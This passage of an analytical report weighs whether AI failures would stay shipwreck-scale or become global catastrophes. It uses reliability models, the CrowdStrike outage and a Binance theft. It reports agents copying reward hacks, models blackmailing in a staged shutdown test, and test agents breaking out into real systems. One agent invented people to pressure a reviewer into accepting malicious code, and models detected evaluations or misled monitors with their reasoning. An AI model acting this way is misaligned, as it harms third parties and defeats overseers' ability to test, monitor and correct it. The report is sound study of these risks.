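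For now, AI differs from lathes and compilers only in how much it contributes to its own improvement, because people still choose much of what to build and can decline to build it. The difference would become one of kind if AI systems could keep improving without people. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI, which requires progress at about twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra judged on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had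 already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

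## Testing whether a failure would stay local and could be stopped

An AI system that can make plans, run as a thousand copies and help build its successor could still do less damage than a burst boiler. When the *Titanic* sank, no other ship sank with it. Another liner picked up the survivors the same morning, and inquiries in two countries worked out what had gone wrong. Anyone who says that an AI failure would be far worse than a shipwreck has to explain why it would spread, why people couldn't stop it in time, or why they couldn't recover afterwards.

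### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers usually guard against a failure by adding backups. Suppose an AI agent makes payments for a company, and three checks can each block a fraudulent one. Each check misses one fraudulent payment in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one fraudulent payment in a million will get past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001).

That figure is much too low if the checks have a weakness in common. All three might run on the same language model, for example, so that one cleverly worded invoice fools them all. A *common-cause failure* is one in which several systems or safeguards fail together because they share a flaw or a dependency. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the *beta-factor model*, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from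 a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause knocks out every safeguard at once. If each safeguard fails with probability Q, the chance that all three fail together is

β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)³

When Q is 0.01 and a tenth of failures share a cause, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0000007. The three checks then fail together about one time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as if they were independent. A fourth check of the same kind would barely help, because it would shrink only the second term and leave the shared cause in place. Cutting beta from 10 percent to 1 percent would reduce joint failures to about one in 10,000. Making the safeguards different from one another therefore helps more than adding another copy.

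The model is crude, since real shared causes often disable some safeguards but not others. Engineers estimate beta from long records of equipment failures, and AI safeguards have no such records. The nearest substitute is research on whether different language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different developers.

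The 60 percent figure measures whether two models fail in the same way, not how often they fail together, so it is not a value of beta. Some of the agreement may also be harmless, because answer keys contain mistakes, and two models that both gave the right answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Although both studies tested models that are now out of date, they still give a company good reason to doubt that three models from three developers amount to three independent checks.

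### A faulty update and a shared standard

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine configuration update to the software that watches its customers' Windows computers for intruders. The update contained one more input than the software had rules for, and the computers crashed. According to the company's statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), CrowdStrike had used its validation procedures for a decade without encountering such a mismatch.

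Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an early estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix, put the direct loss to those 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The six airlines among them lost about $860 million, while the 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million in total. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most of the affected services came back within six hours, but about 8 percent stayed down for more than two days.

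This failure was close to what Virilio called an integral accident, since it set off many others. The loss was also on the scale of a shipwreck, because society could investigate it and recover. The damage depended on what work the machines did and how long people could manage without them.

Sharing a supplier also has benefits. Meyers compares CrowdStrike's network to community immunity, because the system uses what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. A company that left the network to avoid the next faulty update would also lose that protection.

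Some dependencies are wider than the one on CrowdStrike. Browsers and messaging apps around the world protect data with a small number of public standards, and a flaw in one of them would exist everywhere at once. Large quantum computers would break many of the older standards, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reports that support for this newer kind of encryption among devices connecting to the company's network rose from under 3 percent at the start of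 2024 to over 60 percent in February 2026.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a new attack on some lattice problems, found by one of its AI models. A panel of cryptographers judged that it falls far short of breaking the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack gains its advantage as one size parameter grows very large, whereas the standards keep that parameter at 256 and gain strength in another way. To break even the weakest version of either standard, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits. The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter for the standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

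The lattice results are therefore evidence that systems worldwide are exposed, not that they have failed. In line with the beta-factor model, the panel recommends combining schemes that use different mathematics, and wants standards bodies to approve more designs "even at some cost in efficiency". Many connections already combine ML-KEM, which is lattice-based, with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. But a large quantum computer would break the older method, leaving ML-KEM as the only protection against an attacker who had one.

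AI models also found separate weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that American security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The newer standards don't share the weaknesses, so organizations can switch to them. Still, a common cause of failure can evidently go unnoticed in every copy of a system for years.

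### Agents that copy one another

Cheating can also spread to AI agents that would rarely have cheated alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

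Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, and 94 percent of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat was still a working example of how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway.

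Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

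Several countermeasures worked, though some left a great deal of cheating.

| Countermeasure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record reversing the acceptance after an audit | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest agent, before any acceptance | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents across a network, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

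In another comparison, warnings worked much better if they came before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After such a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated, but 82 percent did when it came later. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes.

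These experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure that appears when they work together, but weaker evidence of how far the failure would spread in practice. About 80 percent of the agents, including all those in the networks, ran on the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. A few such agents might have slowed the spread, but Vaid didn't test networks that mixed models. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so buyers can't assume that Claude models are always the honest ones.

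### How long people have to respond

When a failure is spreading, the damage depends heavily on how soon people stop it. If the harm doubles every d days and people take T days to correct it, the harm grows in that time by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Suppose the harm doubles every three days. If correction takes six days, the harm grows fourfold, but if it takes 30 days, the harm grows 1,024-fold. Taking five times as long to respond therefore allows 256 times as much harm. Slowing the spread can be as effective as responding sooner. If the harm doubled every six days, a 30-day response would let it grow only 32-fold.

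T includes the time people need to notice a problem, find its cause and agree on what to do. If noticing takes 20 of the 30 days and switching the system off takes two, an instant off switch would reduce the final harm by a little over a third. Noticing the problem 12 days sooner would cut the harm to a sixteenth. So companies may gain more from monitoring and incident reports than from a faster shutdown.

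Harms can double repeatedly when each new case can produce others. Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days in several European countries in March 2020, and infections by computer worms such as Slammer have doubled within seconds. This growth slows when few new victims remain. Cheating in Vaid's networks took about two rounds to double, but at 30 percent it could not have doubled twice more, because that would have exceeded 100 percent.

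Many other harms don't double. A biased model that assesses loans does about the same damage every day, so taking 30 days to stop it instead of six results in about five times the damage. A theft like the one from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 may be complete before anybody can respond.

The CrowdStrike update did most of its damage almost at once. The company withdrew it at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Repair took much longer, because a computer that kept crashing couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to fix many machines by hand. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later. When a failure spreads this fast, even a quick response comes too late for most of the victims, so the delay has to come before the release.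 CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group of machines first, then to larger ones, which loosens what Perrow called tight coupling. If the first group had included 1 percent of the machines that crashed, and staff had noticed the fault there, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million.

AI agents can leave people very little time to stop a failure. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents honestly solved 37 problems before one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the agents clear the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected by checking the fake solutions, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A supervisor who checked once an hour might have missed the whole episode. Vaid suggests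 that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which puts a delay where it is needed, before acceptance.

Governments and whole industries take far longer to correct a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to replace it sooner in their most critical systems. That is fast for a large organization but slow compared with how quickly a worm spreads. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a rule that takes two years to write will also apply to much more capable systems than the ones it was written for.

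### Losses that build up without one large event

People can stop a failure only if they notice it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, from *accumulative* risk. On the accumulative account, smaller disruptions weaken society's *resilience*, its capacity to withstand harm and recover, until some further event causes a permanent collapse. The disruptions might include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. The final event could be modest and need not involve AI.

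Small losses can add up when disruptions come faster than a society can recover. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of spare capacity, such as savings, trained staff and public trust. Each disruption removes 10 units, and the society regains 2 a month. If disruptions come every six months, it recovers fully each time. If they come every four months, it regains only 8 units before the next one. After 25 of these four-month cycles, or a little over eight years, it has lost half its capacity, although no disruption was larger than the first. It could no longer absorb a shock of 60 units, which it could have absorbed at the start.

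In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that ordinary AI might make other disasters more likely without causing one itself. For example, governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may neglect safety and cooperate less, which could raise the risk of war. AI could have this effect without being superintelligent, and the effect would be hard to see in any single product's accident record.

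The accumulative argument is coherent, but it depends mainly on damage arriving faster than people repair it, and nobody has shown that for AI. Kasirzadeh says that critical thresholds exist but leaves their values to other work, so a reader can't tell whether society is near one. After the CrowdStrike outage, customers got their machines back within days and the company changed how it releases updates, which is the opposite of accumulating weakness. Public trust may take longer to restore than computers. Researchers could test the argument by comparing recovery times across similar disruptions. If hospitals took longer to recover from each successive outage, that would be a warning even if every outage were small.

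*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people could lose control of their future without any collapse. In its account, institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Influence in one area can also bring influence in another, as when firms that hardly need human workers use their wealth to shape the law. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

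The weakest step in this argument is probably the move from economic dependence to political power. Retired people have little bargaining power as workers, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Oil revenue has allowed some governments to ignore their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Institutions built while people have bargaining power might survive its loss. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts, police and army, and that AI might take over those jobs too, a situation no country has faced.

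Gradual disempowerment would give people years to object, which is more time than a computer worm or an epidemic allows. But people might not know when to object, because each step might be popular and make sense on its own. A hospital could check every year whether its staff can still treat patients without its AI system, and a legislature could check whether it can still cancel a contract with an AI supplier. Repeated failures of these checks would be better evidence of gradual disempowerment than the number of tasks that people have delegated.

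### What would limit the damage

The most direct way to limit the spread of a failure is to use a diversity of systems. More than 99 percent of Windows machines survived the CrowdStrike outage because they didn't run the faulty software or didn't receive the update. AI products are less diverse than their number suggests, since many run on the same few models and different models share errors. A company can add diversity by using three AI suppliers, but this costs money and creates more contracts to manage and more places for an intruder to enter.

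People can sometimes take over by hand even when an attack succeeds. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers still knew how to use them. An operator that cuts manual controls or training to save money might see no difference for years, until an emergency. Manual fallback also works best when the failure is obvious. A nurse can switch to paper when a screen goes blank, but may not know to do so when the screen shows a wrong but plausible dose.

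Killing people who live far apart is harder than disabling computers that run the same software. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, a ship brought the virus to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. An attacker could release a pathogen in many places at once, but would still have to reach islands, isolated communities and countries that had closed their borders.

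Dispersal is a much stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to those of a global catastrophe. Ten million people is less than a third of the population of greater Tokyo, so a loss of that size could happen in a few cities while most of the world escaped. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the barriers to an existential catastrophe, such as intervention and recovery, can share vulnerabilities. For example, a long power cut could stop both the communications people need to organize a quarantine and the factories that make vaccines. Multiplying the chances of each barrier failing, as if they were independent, would repeat the mistake about the three payment checks.

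## Reading incidents and near misses as evidence

No AI failure has killed anywhere near ten million people, so anyone debating whether one could must reason from much smaller events. Many such events occurred in 2026. AI models broke into companies' real systems during safety tests, and thieves stole about $6.3 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, partly through the exchange's own AI tool. Several of these events were *near misses*, which did little harm but could have done much more in slightly different circumstances. People can read the same near miss as a warning of disaster or as proof of good safeguards.

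### How far an incident should move a judgement

Suppose the *shipwreck hypothesis* is that losses from AI will stay on the scale of a shipwreck, and the *catastrophe hypothesis* is that AI could cause a global catastrophe. An incident is evidence for the catastrophe hypothesis only if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the other. A frightening incident that was equally likely under both is not evidence for either.

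Suppose the catastrophe hypothesis is true in 10 of 100 possible worlds and the shipwreck hypothesis is true in the other 90. Someone who can't tell which world they live in should give the catastrophe hypothesis a probability of 10 percent. Now suppose a certain kind of near miss happens within a year in 40 percent of the catastrophe worlds and 20 percent of the shipwreck worlds, which is 4 catastrophe worlds and 18 shipwreck worlds. Someone who sees the near miss must be in one of those 22 worlds, so the probability rises to 4 in 22, or about 18 percent.

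The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the incident if catastrophe is possible ÷ its probability if losses stay shipwreck-scale)

A belief of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The near miss was twice as likely under the catastrophe hypothesis as under the alternative, so the odds become 2 to 9, which is again about 18 percent. If it had been equally likely under both, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the belief would stay at 10 percent. The table shows the new belief for other starting points.

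| Belief before | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

Anyone who would worry more after a near miss has to worry slightly less after a year without one. In the same example, 6 catastrophe worlds and 72 shipwreck worlds have no near miss, so such a year should lower the belief from 10 percent to just under 8.

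Three unrelated near misses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability of a belief from 10 percent to 47 percent. If all three had the same cause, they would be only slightly stronger evidence than one, and it is easy to overstate the evidence by counting them separately.

The ratios are judgements, since nobody can observe 100 worlds, but the method is still useful because people have to state which features of an incident they would expect under one hypothesis and not the other. The most informative features are the size of the loss, how it spread and how well people recovered. The kind of danger also matters. Break-ins to computer networks provide very little evidence about whether a small group could make a pathogen, the danger Gates fears most.

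### A staged blackmail

The blackmail case of 2025 came from a test Anthropic designed to see whether a model would behave this way. Researchers invented a company, its e-mails and an employee who planned to shut the model down. They let the model find compromising information about the employee, and it threatened to reveal it. The "accident" in Fortune therefore had no victim and caused no loss.

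A staged test can estimate how often a model misbehaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. Similarly, driving a car into a wall shows a car maker what happens to the car in a crash, but not how often drivers crash. If a model resorted to blackmail half the time when it had the motive and the means, and one deployment in a million gave it both, blackmail would occur in one deployment in two million. If one deployment in a thousand gave it both, blackmail would occur in one in 2,000.

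The test is evidence that a model can choose coercion without being told to, which is one premise of the argument that a capable system might resist correction. It provides no evidence about the size or spread of any harm, or about recovery from it, because no one was harmed.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described the breach as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear during safety testing itself.

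*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network, and they were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

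The losses were small. One model took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry's security software removed it. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the victims by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

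At first, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reached a similar conclusion about both companies' breaches. He called OpenAI's "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome (McKerchar, 2026). If so, the incidents support the remedy claim, since engineers already know how to isolate a network. But OpenAI's network was meant to be isolated, and its models still found a way out.

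Anthropic later changed its mind about its models in a longer assessment, which also reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued the task even when that could do harm. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. What had looked like an accident was therefore at least partly misalignment, though Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task or of any attempt to hide.

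The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models stayed on task throughout. This is in tension with the hot mess study, in which longer attempts were more erratic, but investigators would probably have missed runs in which the models drifted off task and achieved nothing.

The most worrying incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three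 days before that alert.

There was a little evidence of spread. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats from a shared record. The evidence on recovery was better. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. It could resume most of the work by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those changes improved the test environment but not the models. In late September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted this sort of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

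These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI, but only one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, had not told them what they must not do there, and in some runs had mistakenly given them a task that seemed impossible. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where developers' safeguards are switched on.

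A publicity stunt to show off the models seems unlikely, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. GitHub, where AISI's agents had approached the volunteer, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and AISI and Anthropic published embarrassing details of their own mistakes. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

Both hypotheses predict that capable agents will sometimes overstep and that early losses will be small. The unprompted deception, the victims who noticed nothing and the agents that used one another's work fit the catastrophe hypothesis slightly better, while the quick repairs slightly favor the shipwreck hypothesis. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 seems defensible, which would raise a 10 percent belief in the catastrophe hypothesis to between 12 and 14 percent. It would be wrong to apply the ratio once for each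 of the four break-ins at Anthropic, because all of them came from tests that one partner had built and connected to the internet by mistake.

### A simulated network and a real theft

In April 2026, a model beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Eight months later, in December, AISI published the results of a harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

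*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

An active security team could make a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. In exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, human testers got into both a water utility and a government organization. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility's staff quickly detected and blocked them, while the government organization failed to act on its alerts. An AI system that can enter a network nobody is monitoring might therefore fail against the utility but succeed against the government organization.

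The Zero Energy test is strong evidence about whether AI models can attack a network, but weak evidence about how far such attacks would spread. If an attack cost $50, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $50,000, so cost would do little to limit the spread. The limits would have to come from defenders, safeguards on the models, and differences between networks. AISI's test of one undefended network didn't measure any of these.

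The Binance theft, by contrast, caused an actual loss: North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange in October 2026, after a campaign that began in June with a fake job interview. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. He said every other step was conventional and "none of it required a model".

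Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more weight on AI. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers. The two views are compatible, since AI could help many thieves without having been essential to this theft. Segal's account is more useful for judging the case because it describes the theft step by step. It suggests that a company's own AI tools can give attackers a way in, much as a stolen master key can.

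The loss was more than six times the $1 billion in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk, but only about 1/1,600 of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković treat as a global catastrophe. It was also limited to what was in the accounts the thieves reached. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected the company to recover. The indirect harm could be larger, since United Nations investigators have said that North Korea pays for weapons programmes with stolen cryptocurrency. But a limited theft by mostly conventional means is about as likely under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 despite the size of the loss.

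### What incident databases count and miss

Individual cases may be unusual, so researchers also collect incidents in databases. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group maintains, gathers reports of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly from the news. It held more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that searches news articles automatically.

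A rising count of AI incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are writing about it more. If use had doubled in the year that incidents rose by 56 percent, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by 22 percent. The count also gives a fake celebrity video the same weight as a death. It is therefore useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but not for estimating how likely they are or how large a loss could become.

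Databases that depend on news reports also miss anything that nobody notices or publicizes. The break-ins at Anthropic would probably have stayed unknown if the company hadn't looked for them. Its first search missed the January incident, which staff found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. Newspapers couldn't run a search like this, and few companies would want to publish what they found.

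RAND researcher Brian Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of business and national life. He starts from Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Companies are adding unpredictable, fast-acting agents to systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five firms said it had a mature way of governing these agents. Agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code.

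Jackson says the costs so far have been modest and have fallen mostly on whoever caused them. He sees small failures as a possible sign that companies are learning. He worries more about the total cost, because a thousand incidents at $1 billion each would cancel a trillion dollars of benefit from AI, although none of them alone would come close to a global catastrophe. His four scenarios run from occasional small "fires" to a firestorm in which the damage far exceeds the benefits and failures spread across borders.

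His argument is mostly about a world between the extremes, and it implies that incidents would probably increase even if the shipwreck hypothesis is true. An increase is therefore at most weak evidence for the catastrophe hypothesis. A change in who is harmed would be more informative. The breaches of July 2026 already fit Jackson's description less well than earlier incidents did, because the victims had no part in the tests.

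### When a near miss reassures people

Engineers found damaged seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets after flights that landed safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this kind of reasoning in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission and judged his or her performance. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in some, failed in some, and was saved only by luck in others. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants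 decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving when a storm might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although that good luck had not made the rover safer.

How people describe a near miss can change how they respond to it. In later experiments on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that hadn't happened, but were more likely to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. AISI's incident can be described either way. One could say that a volunteer spotted the malicious code and the system worked. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

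One success is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that reviewers catch 99 percent of such attempts or only 50 percent. After one catch, the probability that the rate is 99 percent rises from 50 to 66 percent. It takes five catches in a row to raise it above 95 percent. The observer has also learned from the first catch that agents make such attempts, which may be more important.

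### When a model suspects a test

Controlled tests are an alternative when incidents are hard to interpret, but they are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answer evaluators want to see. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in AISI's tests.

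An invented example shows how much a good test result could be weakened as evidence if an unsafe model suspects it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes the test 99 percent of the time, and an unsafe model that doesn't suspect a test passes 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2 percent. Now suppose an unsafe model suspects a test 96 percent of the time, and passes 95 percent of the time when it does. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 9 percent, so it provides almost no evidence that the model is safe.

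The example assumes the worst case, because a model that considers that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily believe it or act differently. But there is some evidence that the belief and the behavior are linked. In Anthropic's 2025 study of blackmail, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in less than 7 percent of those in which it said it was being tested.

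A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated can also behave worse. Mythos 5 justified its attack on real systems by repeatedly saying that they were simulated. When Anthropic recreated that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Before acting, the newer models always said that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the recreation. The results therefore don't show how often the newer models would attack a real company, or prove that they are safer than Mythos 5 in real use.

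More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to make convincing. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name. Monitoring models in ordinary use requires no staging, but a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that monitors reading this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing was real.

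### Observations that would favour each hypothesis

These observations would be more probable if AI losses stay shipwreck-scale:

- Failures of more capable agents stop inside the organization where they began, and technical barriers stop them without anyone having to be alert or lucky.
- Harm per hour of agent use falls as companies give agents more access.
- Organizations recover faster from each new failure of the same kind.

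These would be more probable if a global catastrophe is possible:

- One flaw or one group of agents disables many organizations at once, along with their backups.
- Agents keep running or copying themselves after their operators have tried to stop them.
- A small group uses AI to complete a step towards a mass-casualty weapon that previously required a state.
- Investigators of a serious incident can find nothing except luck that kept the loss from growing.

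## Estimating a loss larger than any on record

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so even a long run of worrying incidents would not show how probable one is. Anyone estimating the probability has to extrapolate from smaller losses, reason from the years without a disaster, calculate a limit from theory, or ask well-informed people. Insurers, engineers and physicists have used all these methods on other dangers, and their mistakes help show how far to trust each one.

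### Extending the record of past losses

The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the average height. Deaths in war vary far more. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports 7,900 battle deaths for the median war between states since 1823 and 16.6 million for the Second World War, about 2,100 times as many. Losses like these have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total.

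The usual formula for a heavy tail is a *power law*. Among events that cause a loss of at least m, the chance that the loss reaches x is

P(loss ≥ x) = (x ÷ m)^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common. Lowering a makes the tail heavier. In the table, m is 100 deaths.

| Deaths | a = 1.5 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
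|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 32 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 630 |
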